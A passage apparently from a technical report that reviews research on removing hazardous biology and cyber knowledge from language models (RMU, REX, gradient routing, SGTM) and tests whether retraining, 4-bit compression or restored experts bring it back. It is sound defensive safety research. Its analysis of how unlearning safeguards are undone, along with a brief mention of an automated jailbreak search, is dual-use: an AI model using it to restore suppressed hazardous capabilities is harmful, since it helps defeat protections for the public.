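Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to one kind of localization. Causal tracing ranks parts of a model by their effect on the final answer, which favours the parts that extract a fact from the internal state and turn it into a word. The fact may have entered that state much earlier. If a developer changes only the later parts, the model still looks up the fact, and another prompt or a little retraining can bring it out.

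Guo and colleagues therefore searched for the lookup itself in three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B). One set of facts linked 1,567 athletes to baseball, basketball or football. To find where this information enters, they trained simple classifiers called probes to predict an athlete's sport from the internal state after each layer. The probes became much more accurate between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLP blocks in those ranges as the lookup. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they first found the parts that write the answer and then the MLP blocks that feed those parts.

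In one test, the researchers trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball, changing only the chosen parameters. They then asked the same question in multiple-choice format, with four sports as options. The figures below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam, included to detect damage to the rest of the model.

| Parameters allowed to change | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
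|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Fact lookup | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

After training aimed by attribution patching, the models never gave the right answer to the original prompt but picked it from a list 76.7% of the time, so they still had the information and had lost one way of expressing it. With training aimed at the lookup, the multiple-choice score fell to 11.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These models had probably learned to avoid the word "basketball", which was always the right answer in this test.

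Guo and colleagues ran their main relearning test on a different task. They taught the models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sport for half of those athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the original answers after edits aimed by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits aimed at the lookup. Using probes, they also found that early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly when the edited components had been chosen by their effect on the output, but much less when the edits targeted the lookup.

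This is good evidence that the choice of parameters matters, and that output effects are a bad way to choose them. The evidence for targeting the lookup in particular is weaker. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues report that several cruder choices were competitive in the relearning test, including training the whole model and training randomly chosen MLP blocks. On CounterFact, no method let the model recover more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish between them. With three sports to choose from, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so if the 20% is plain accuracy, the retrained models were still repeating false answers they had learned rather than having no answer.

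One of their experiments comes closer to excision. They learned a mask that sets some weights to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them, rather than adjusting the weights' values. Masks limited to the lookup again held up best when the question was put in multiple-choice form. For 16 CounterFact facts, the lookup region contained 1.13 billion parameters. Its dimensions match Gemma-2-9B, so the region would be about an eighth of that model. The masks they compared each removed about six million weights, which is a lot for 16 facts, though they chose that number for the comparison and fewer might be enough.

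### From one fact to a subject

Expert-level virology is more than a long list of facts, and even the facts would be hard to edit. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit one fact at a time, and they found that a model stores a fact separately in each direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged. Their later method, MEMIT, spreads edits over several layers and handles thousands of facts. But someone still has to write down each fact, and for a hazardous subject that would mean compiling the dangerous material in order to remove it.

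Retraining a model on some facts in a subject can also restore others. Guo and colleagues edited models to change every basketball player's sport to golf, then retrained them on the truth for half of the players. Accuracy on the other half returned to 100% for every editing method. They reasonably discount this result because a model can learn the single rule that all these players play basketball. Biology has no rule that simple, but it does have families of organisms with shared mechanisms, so someone who restores part of the subject may also recover some of the rest without training on it.

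Many of the concepts involved are also used in harmless biology, so edits could damage that knowledge too. In ROME's formula, editing one subject affects others with overlapping keys, and facts from a single field probably overlap more than facts about unrelated landmarks. One edit lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by about three points. Multiplying that figure by several thousand edits would not give a sensible forecast, but this is the kind of damage to look for.

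Procedures are even harder to locate than facts, and researchers have no comparable map of them for models of any size. Causal tracing requires a subject to corrupt and a short answer whose probability can be tracked. Tasks such as finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program or working out why a cell culture has died have neither. Meng and colleagues note that they did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently from short factual statements. The largest model in any of these tracing and editing experiments was GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters. Its average traces looked much like those of GPT-2 XL, although attention in the early layers seemed to matter more.

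### Do experts specialize by subject?

Mixture-of-experts models divide their layers into blocks called experts. If one expert had come to specialize in virology during training, a developer could leave it out of the release. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang et al., 2024) looked for specialization by subject in a model with eight experts in each layer, two of them active for each token. The router distributed text from physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy articles in almost the same way. The experts seemed to specialize more by syntax. For instance, indentation in code often went to the same experts.

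Models with more and smaller experts can specialize further. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff et al., 2024) describes a model with 64 experts in each layer, eight of them active at a time. Some of these experts are active on scientific papers or code far more often than chance would predict. But "scientific papers" is a much broader category than virology and is partly defined by writing style.

Routing counts also measure how often an expert processes a kind of text, which is different from what the expert stores. An expert that handles a large share of biology text may also handle plenty of chemistry and cookery. To show that an expert holds a subject, someone has to remove the expert and apply the three questions for any withholding proposal to the remaining model. Unplanned specialization gives a developer candidates for that test, but no assurance that any of them will pass.

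### Three meanings of "distributed"

People who doubt that a developer can withhold knowledge often say that the knowledge is distributed through the weights. "Distributed" can mean three things here, each with different consequences for an open-weight release.

Saying that knowledge is "spread through shared weights" can mean that a fact is spread over many parameters. The evidence for this is strong for simple facts. Meng and colleagues had to restore about ten MLP blocks to see a clear effect, and the lookup that Guo and colleagues found also extended over several layers. But a component's size alone doesn't prevent a release from withholding it, since Omni's pixel decoder has two billion parameters and can be removed.

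"Distributed" can also mean that the parameters that store a dangerous fact also serve harmless purposes. This claim matters most for whether removing the fact would damage the rest of the model, and the superposition hypothesis predicts it. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400), so it could give each concept its own neuron only if it had no more than 307,200 concepts to represent. Under superposition, a model represents each concept as a direction in its internal state, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. It can fit in far more concepts than it has neurons as long as few concepts are active at once.

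ROME fits this picture, since it writes along directions and worked much better than the method that edits single neurons. But some facts share weights less than others. In the basketball test, models lost access to a narrow set of facts while their scores on other athletes stayed above 98%, so at least some facts can be separated from related ones. Whether the same holds for a whole hazardous subject would have to be tested on that subject. Gradient routing is meant to reduce sharing during training by controlling which parameters each kind of data can update.

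The third meaning is that a model stores knowledge redundantly, so that one part can take over when another is gone. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. They find this surprising because arbitrarily rearranging a model's layers normally does serious damage to its performance. But swapping two adjacent layers does little harm, so neighbouring layers may be interchangeable in a way that distant ones aren't.

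McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), switched off attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts, and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss immediately, without retraining. The model had not been trained with random parts switched off, which would have been an obvious explanation for such backups.

A later layer that compensates in this way may be working from information still in the state rather than from a second copy of the fact. None of these experiments shows that models generally keep complete spare copies of what they know. But compensation makes simple deletion tests hard to interpret. If a developer removes a part and the model's answers barely change, the part may still have been important, because later layers may have compensated for its removal. If the answers do disappear, enough may remain elsewhere for a short retraining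 to restore them, as happened with the facts about athletes that had been edited using causal tracing.

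## Removing hazardous knowledge from a model that is already trained

Training a large model is expensive, so a developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a finished one will want to remove it without starting again. Most researchers working on this problem change the model's existing parameters. One recent method instead tries to gather the knowledge into extra parameters that the developer can delete.

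### How RMU works

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is one of the most widely used unlearning methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026). It needs two kinds of text: forget data, which covers the unwanted subject, and retain data, which is ordinary writing. The researcher picks one layer and trains the model to change the internal state that leaves it. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes, which in slightly simpler notation is

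L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

In the first term, x_f is a piece of forget text and h(x_f) is the state it produces. The target is c·u, where u is a random direction that the researcher draws once and keeps fixed, and c sets the target's size. This term reaches zero when every token of hazardous text produces the same meaningless state. In the second term, x_r is retain text and h₀ comes from a frozen copy of the original model, so the loss rises if the model processes ordinary text differently than before. The weight α balances the two terms. Choosing c takes some tuning, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that adjusts c to the size of the states being overwritten.

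After this training, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers whether a question is about anthrax or smallpox, so they have little to base an answer on.

RMU comes from the team that built WMDP. One version of the paper by Li and colleagues presents a similar method, CUT, which replaces RMU's random direction with the difference between the internal states produced by the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a subject. Li and colleagues calculated the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. For biology, they used PubMed research papers as the forget data and Wikipedia as the retain data. In Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, CUT lowered the WMDP biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In a larger model, an automated search for prompts that break through safeguards succeeded against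 the original in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the CUT-treated model after 2,500 steps.

### Why RMU counts as suppression

Those results are encouraging for a model behind an interface. In an open-weight release, the recipient also gets the parameters, and RMU leaves most of them unchanged. A typical run on a 40-layer model changes only layers 7 to 9, so the other 37 keep the values they had when the model could answer the questions. RMU trains the three changed layers to detect hazardous text and overwrite the model's internal representation of it. Someone who can train the model may only need to train them to stop overwriting it.

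Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the internal states of their treated models, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. But a probe can detect only what is in those states, which CUT has overwritten, so the result is weak evidence about what the weights could produce after a small change. Li and colleagues themselves write that CUT does not prevent relearning in open models.

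Some other unlearning methods fail even in conversation. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, told treated models when an answer was wrong and let them try again. On four-option questions, a model that guesses and always changes a wrong answer would score 50% after the second try. Llama-3-8B treated with Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which trains a model to disfavour the forget text, rose from 24.9% to 69.7%. The same model treated with RMU rose only from 26.9% to 31.9%, largely because it rarely changed its answer. When Pan and Wang removed its first answer from the options, it chose correctly from the remaining three 36.8% of the time, not much better than chance. They interpret this as rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure. Either way, retraining an RMU model is a better way to recover the knowledge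 than asking it again.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for removal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. If a developer has really removed the fact, the finished weights should look no different from those it would have got had the other year been the right one, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

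I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Researchers can't calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with a retraining attack. They split a set of unlearned facts into five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess the others, such as the years of separate historical events. If the model improved on the fifth group, the information must still have been in its weights, because it could not have learned those answers from the other four. The retraining and test facts were still related in one way, since both came from the set that the model had supposedly forgotten.

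Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and three sets of facts it had learned in pretraining: years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions without the overlapping ones. The model retrained on 628 questions and then took a test of 157. Deeb and Roger tried RMU and two other methods. One raises the model's error on the forget data while lowering it on the retain data, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. They measured

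recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. Dividing by the retrained original's score is sensible, because practice with the question format could raise any model's score. But the rate is a ratio of raw scores, and guessing alone earns 25%. If the retrained original scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%. That is about 80% of the original's lead over guessing, which would still be most of the knowledge.

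Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the historical dates until the model's accuracy on the questions it was supposed to retain had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates. So the need to preserve the model's other knowledge does not fully explain why the removal was weak.

Results differed for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the two other methods. Researchers who test unlearning on recently added facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after retraining on the other groups, so the retraining itself taught it little about the missing ones.

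The attack can show that information is still present but can't prove that it is gone, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Deeb and Roger also point out that their design doesn't work for skills such as coding, because skills are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### When compression undoes unlearning

A recipient can also weaken unlearning by accident. Many people who run open models first compress them to 4 bits per weight, which cuts memory use to about a quarter. This compression rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values.

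*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) explains why rounding a model's weights can reverse unlearning. Ordinary training spreads its changes over billions of weights, so each change is tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typical change was around one millionth, while the smallest rounding step in the MLP blocks was about 0.00084. A weight therefore rounds to the same number before and after unlearning, unless it lies close to a boundary between two rounded values.

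Sadhu and colleagues tried six methods on WMDP's biology questions. Compression undid some of the effect of the methods that had made the model forget a meaningful amount, while the methods that survived compression had mostly changed very little to begin with. The recovery was modest, at up to 5 percentage points according to the abstract and 6 to 7 according to the introduction. An earlier result they cite, from ICLR 2025, was much worse, with up to 83% recovery. They did not test RMU, and they wrongly describe it as working "without weight edits", when it trains weights in the chosen layers.

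Their remedy, MANSU, has three steps:

1. It estimates how much each MLP block contributes to answers on the forget data and selects the ten highest-ranked blocks. This set is the "circuit".
2. It trains only weights in those blocks, and leaves alone the small share that matter most for ordinary text. The weights it does change make up about 3.2% of the model.
3. It checks every changed weight at the end. If the change is smaller than the rounding step, MANSU enlarges it to that size, so that the compressed weight should also differ from the original.

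On the biology questions, compression lowered the MANSU model's score by a further 4 points, and its MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original. By the paper's calculation, concentrating the training in a circuit is not enough without the third step, because the changes would be large enough on their own only if they were spread over fewer than 0.001% of the weights.

The choice of circuit still made a difference. Sadhu and colleagues measured how much the contributions inside it had changed, where 0 means no change. Their circuit scored 1.14, and a random selection of the same size scored 0.74. This is some evidence for localization, but the random selection produced about two-thirds of the effect. Surviving compression is also a much weaker property than surviving retraining, because an attacker can deliberately train the same weights back across the same boundaries.

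### Moving knowledge into experts that can be deleted

Rounding a model's weights can't restore parameters that were left out of the release, and a recipient can't train them back to their old values by undoing a small change. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) presents REX, a method intended for this kind of removal in mixture-of-experts models. Experts don't usually specialize in a subject as narrow as virology on their own, so REX adds new experts and tries to make the model depend on them for hazardous text. SGTM and GRAM, by contrast, build removable parts during pretraining.

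Jin and colleagues tested REX on three open-weight models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2 have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B has 30 layers with 128 experts per layer. All three select eight experts per token. The researchers took hazardous text from the biology and cyber forget data published with WMDP, and general text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

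REX begins by counting how often the router selects each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two frequencies, along with the router entries that select them. It then scales down the originals, usually by half. At full strength, they would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would badly damage the rest of the model.

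In the next stage of training, which Jin and colleagues call relocation, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router. General text updates only the original experts and the router, and it never passes through the new experts during this stage. The attention blocks and other shared parts stay frozen. The original experts therefore have to handle general text without the new ones, and nothing in their training reinforces the hazardous knowledge they still hold.

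Two penalties teach the router to keep the kinds of text apart. Let z be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5, the first penalty is proportional to

max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

It disappears once the new experts get at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The second penalty applies only to general text:

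max(0, 0.1 − (s − t))

Here s is the eighth-highest score among the original experts and t is the highest score among the new ones. It pushes every new expert's score below the cut-off for selection, so that the model will not route general text to the new experts even when no constraint prevents it.

After relocation, the developer deletes the new experts and their router entries. A light round of RMU on the remaining experts in three early layers then suppresses some of the knowledge left behind.

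"Relocation" is a slightly misleading name for what happened in several runs. According to the training settings, the new experts stayed fixed during this stage in four of the six combinations of model and subject, including Qwen3.5 on biology, and hazardous text trained only the router. The new experts in those runs were copies of the originals with a little noise added, so they contained the hazardous knowledge from the moment REX made them. Training then weakened the knowledge in the originals and sent hazardous text to the copies.

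### Whether the deleted experts mattered

Removing any set of experts might hurt a model, so Jin and colleagues ran a control on Intern-S2 after relocation for biology. In each of five trials, they deleted as many randomly chosen original experts as there were new ones. The WMDP score averaged 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before the deletion. Deleting the new experts lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was almost the same in both cases, at 82.4% and 82.3%.

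The selection therefore matters, though random experts are an easy control to beat. A stricter control would delete the eight most biology-heavy experts per layer from the original model, without relocation. Comparing REX's parts gives some idea of what the training adds. When training used only the restriction on updates, which comes from SGTM, deleting the new experts left a score of 68.4%. The complete procedure left a lower score of 64.3%, an improvement of about four points, but each result comes from a single training run.

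Jin and colleagues also compare the model with and without the new experts after RMU. Restoring them to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%, and the paper concludes that the knowledge is stored in these experts. That doesn't follow, because the model still scored 62.9% without them before RMU. RMU changed experts in only three layers, and when the new experts are present, the router sends them much of the hazardous text in those layers. Restoring them probably lets the text bypass the experts that RMU scrambled, so the model can again use knowledge stored elsewhere. Deleting the new experts before RMU lowered the score by 18.9 points, which is a better measure of how much it depended on them.

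### The Qwen3.5 biology numbers

The original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% on WMDP's biology questions. Relocation and excision lowered the score to 62.9%, still far above chance. RMU then lowered it to 32.4%. RMU therefore accounts for 30.5 of the 50.8 points lost, and retraining tends to reverse its effects.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out life-science material to avoid teaching biology. When they trained the excised model directly, its score climbed back from 32.4% to 63.0%. When they instead restored the new experts, trained the full model, and deleted the experts again, the score was 42.8%, which they report as their main result. The same fine-tuning raised the score of a model treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

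The share of the removal that remains after fine-tuning is

(original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

For the excised model trained directly, this is (83.2 − 63.0) / (83.2 − 32.4) = 20.2 / 50.8.

| Treatment of Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Removal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning of what is left | 32.4% | 63.0% | 40% |
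| Excision and RMU, then fine-tuning with the experts put back and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% | 80% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% | 13% |

Only the developer can follow the procedure in the second row, since it requires the deleted experts. While those experts are in place, the router sends biology-related text to them, so much of what the model learns or relearns about biology goes into parameters that the developer will delete. A recipient of the released weights doesn't have those experts, so every update goes into parameters that the recipient keeps, as in the first row. The 63.0% figure is therefore the better guide to what happens after release.

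The score after direct fine-tuning is also almost equal to the 62.9% the model scored after excision alone. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern on biology, with 64.6% after direct fine-tuning and 64.3% after excision alone. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of excision. However, direct fine-tuning brought Gemma 4 back only to 55.7%, well short of its 70.2% after excision alone, so this explanation doesn't fit all three models.

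A developer could still fine-tune the full model, delete the experts and publish the result, which would score 42.8% at release. Recipients would then fine-tune it for their own purposes, and Jin and colleagues don't report what a second round of fine-tuning does.

Jin and colleagues do not report a relearning test on hazardous text in the paper or its appendices. The 63.0% came from fine-tuning on data with the life-science material removed. Someone who wants the knowledge back would use biology papers instead, and would probably need less data to do better. Even the ordinary fine-tuning took little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training a model with about three billion active parameters on 250 million tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about 20 processor-hours on A100s running at a fifth of their peak speed, while restoring Chameleon's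 pictures took four. Jin and colleagues also did not test the excised models at 4 bits, which could matter for the part of the removal that depends on RMU.

### The other models and the cyber results

The table gives WMDP scores in per cent for all six combinations. "Direct" means that Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model after deleting the new experts, as a recipient would have to. "Developer" means that they fine-tuned it before deleting them.

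| Model and subject | Original | Excision alone | Excision and RMU | Fine-tuned, direct | Fine-tuned, developer | RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 | 44.1 → 78.3 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 → 82.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 27.5 → 40.6 |
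| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 29.8 | 35.7 → 51.2 |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 26.8 → 35.7 |

The removal seems to last longer for cyber than for biology. After direct fine-tuning, 71% to 74% of the cyber removal remained, compared with 35% to 51% for biology. But the original models scored only 26 to 34 points above guessing on cyber, so there was less to remove and recover. On Gemma 4, excision also contributed very little to the removal. Deleting the experts before RMU lowered the original score by less than three points, and after direct fine-tuning, the model that had received both treatments scored exactly the same as one that had received RMU alone.

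Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods, including RMU. Several made the models unusable. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget text badly, lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology questions to 25.0%, but also lowered its MMLU score to 28.1%. Among the methods that left a usable model, none scored lower than REX after fine-tuning in any of the six combinations. That comparison uses the developer's procedure for REX, while the other models had no removable experts to protect them. With the direct figures, REX still has the lowest score in five of the six combinations, but its lead on biology shrinks from 19–33 points to 5–13. On cyber with Gemma 4, another method scores 0.2 points lower.

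Deletion gives some protection that the other methods lack, even under the conditions a recipient faces, though less than the headline claim. That protection depends on the developer using REX before the first release. The originals of these three models are already public, so anyone who wants their full biology knowledge can download it. A leak would have much the same effect on a new model, because anyone who obtained the deleted experts and their router entries could put them back without any training.

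### Damage to neighbouring subjects

The excised model scored 77.2% on MMLU, 5.2 points below the original Qwen3.5's 82.4%, and most of the loss was in subjects close to the hazardous one. The abstract's figure for the effect of excision, less than 3 points, compares the cleaned model with and without its new experts.

An appendix separates out MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of its questions. For the models with biology removed, the scores in per cent were:

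| Model | Biology and health: original | Biology and health: excision and RMU | Other subjects: original | Other subjects: excision and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 81.7 | 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 84.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 70.3 |

All three models lost at least 20 points in biology and health, probably because the experts most active on biology research papers are also used for ordinary biology. Fine-tuning with the developer's procedure restored part of the loss. Qwen3.5, for example, returned to 72.8%, 14 points below its original score.

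RMU alone can do much less damage. With the same settings as in REX's final step, it left Intern-S2 at 85.8% in these subjects while lowering its WMDP biology score to 33.3%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU only blocks the answers to the hazardous questions, whereas excision also removes the surrounding knowledge. Fine-tuning later returned that RMU model to 81.0% on WMDP, which supports their interpretation. On Gemma 4, however, their separately tuned RMU model scored 60.4% in biology and health, about the same as REX.

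Removing cyber knowledge did similar damage to MMLU's four computer-science subjects. Qwen3.5 fell from 81.8% to 58.5%, Intern-S2 from 87.4% to 72.1%, and Gemma 4 from 69.7% to 47.3%. These subjects make up 3% of the questions, so overall MMLU scores fell by less than 3 points. Gemma 4 also dropped from 71.4% to 53.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though later fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

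## Training a model so that a capability sits in removable parameters

REX starts from a finished model, so it has to separate hazardous knowledge that ordinary training has already mixed with everything else. On Qwen3.5, it left much of that knowledge in the model. A developer that decides before training what to withhold can instead reserve some parameters for hazardous subjects and control which parameters learn from which documents. If hazardous text changes only the reserved parameters, the developer can delete them after training and release the rest. This seriously challenges the claim that nobody can withhold knowledge.

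### Gradient routing

After each piece of text, the training program works backwards from the model's prediction error to calculate the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The program then adjusts every parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, add a multiplier that depends on the text. In its simplest form, the update becomes

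θ_i ← θ_i − η · m_i(x) · g_i(x)

where θ_i is one parameter, g_i(x) is its gradient on text x, η is the step size, and m_i(x) is the multiplier, which the developer chooses. If every multiplier is 1, this is ordinary training. If a multiplier is 0, the text leaves that parameter unchanged. The model still uses all its parameters to make predictions, and only the learning step differs.

Cloud and colleagues remove a subject from a model with a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. The developer adds spare neurons to some layers and trains the model from scratch, directing updates from text on the unwanted subject to those neurons. The developer then deletes the neurons and briefly trains the model on ordinary text to repair the damage.

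The researchers tested this on virology with a 20-layer model of 0.7 billion parameters. The training text was about 13 billion tokens of educational web pages, plus roughly half of the biology papers published with WMDP. The researchers picked 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA", "PCR" and "vaccine", instead of labelling documents. In the first eight layers, updates from these tokens went to 80 chosen neurons per layer. The other twelve layers learned from these tokens as usual.

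The table gives the model's loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. For the last column, the researchers repaired the model with about four million tokens of web text, then retrained it on two of the biology papers and kept the best result.

| Test text | Complete model | Neurons deleted | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
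| The same papers, not counting the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons at first did more damage to ordinary text than to virology, so the separation was far from clean. After the repair, the loss on web text had almost recovered, with the model giving the correct token about 3% less probability on average. The loss on virology was still 0.182 higher, which corresponds to about 17% less probability. The gap was nearly as large without the 20 chosen tokens, so the neurons had learned more about virology than just those words.

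That effect is real but modest, and the retraining used only two papers, which is very little. Cloud and colleagues also don't report the same measurement for a model that had never seen the virology papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the subject the deletion removed.

### Which text updates which parameters

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a stricter version of the earlier method, called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). The earlier method blocks the gradient at the outputs of chosen layers. This also cuts off the signal other parameters need to learn, and it still lets the unwanted text change the second matrix of each MLP block. SGTM computes the full gradient, then sets the entries for protected parameters to zero.

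Before training, the developer divides every layer into a removable part, consisting of some attention heads and MLP neurons, and a permanent part. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups, which SGTM treats differently:

| Training text | Removable part while the model predicts | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Removable part only |
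| Labelled as other subjects | Off | Permanent part only |
| Unlabelled | On | Both parts |

The second row addresses a problem in the virology test, where the rest of the model had come to rely on the neurons that the researchers later deleted. SGTM switches off the removable part for some ordinary text, which trains the permanent part to work without it. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero, which is equivalent to leaving them out of an open release.

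Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each of the model's 16 layers, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. From the model's dimensions, these are about 4.2 million removable parameters, or 1.7% of the total. Wikipedia's topic classifier identified the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Of the remaining text, 10% went into the second group and 90% stayed unlabelled.

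For comparison, they trained models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology.

### How much text it took to relearn biology

The relearning test measured how many biology tokens each model needed to match the biology loss of a model trained on all of Wikipedia. Each model trained on a mixture of half biology and half other text. The model treated with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million.

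The whole Wikipedia collection had about 137 million biology tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so an attacker would need two-thirds as much biology text as the original collection contained. Including the other half of the mixture, the attack used about 184 million tokens, or 3.6% of the roughly five billion on which the model first trained. For a model this small, that training would take little more than an hour on one A100 running at a fifth of its peak speed. The attack would be expensive for a large model if it also took 3.6% of the original training tokens, but nobody has shown that it does.

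SGTM's final model was slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, which might in itself have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran the test on filtered models stopped partway through training, when their general loss matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as many steps to relearn as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which they took as a sign that some of the knowledge had been removed only superficially.

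SGTM therefore relearns about as slowly as a filtered model, and much more slowly than one treated with RMU. Whether it is better than filtering depends on how each method affects the model's other knowledge. Shilov and colleagues express this effect as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38%, for example, means an ordinary training run could have reached the same loss with 38% less computing power.

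| Method | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% (6% elsewhere in the paper) | 92 million |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general subjects because they trained for the same number of steps, and text on those subjects replaced what the filter had removed. On biology, the penalties are 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for the filters, so all three methods removed most of what the ordinary model had learned about it.

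Shilov and colleagues emphasize that, along their training curves, SGTM has a higher biology loss than either filter at any given level of other knowledge. But a developer has to choose between finished models, and among those the weak filter looks like a good choice. It does much less damage to neighbouring subjects than SGTM, and relearning biology takes only 8% less text. This comparison depends on the quality of the labels, however, and the classifier had already found most of the biology.

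The complete SGTM model was also poor at biology before removal, with a compute penalty of 85%. Little of the subject had therefore ended up in the removable parameters, and most of it was never learned. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a safe public version, but it matters a great deal to one who also wants a capable version for vetted researchers. A looser variant, which let biology text update more of the model, reduced the penalty before removal to 30%. After excision, its biology penalty was 88%, somewhat below the 95% for filtering, so the more capable private version came with less thorough removal.

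### Absorption of unlabelled text

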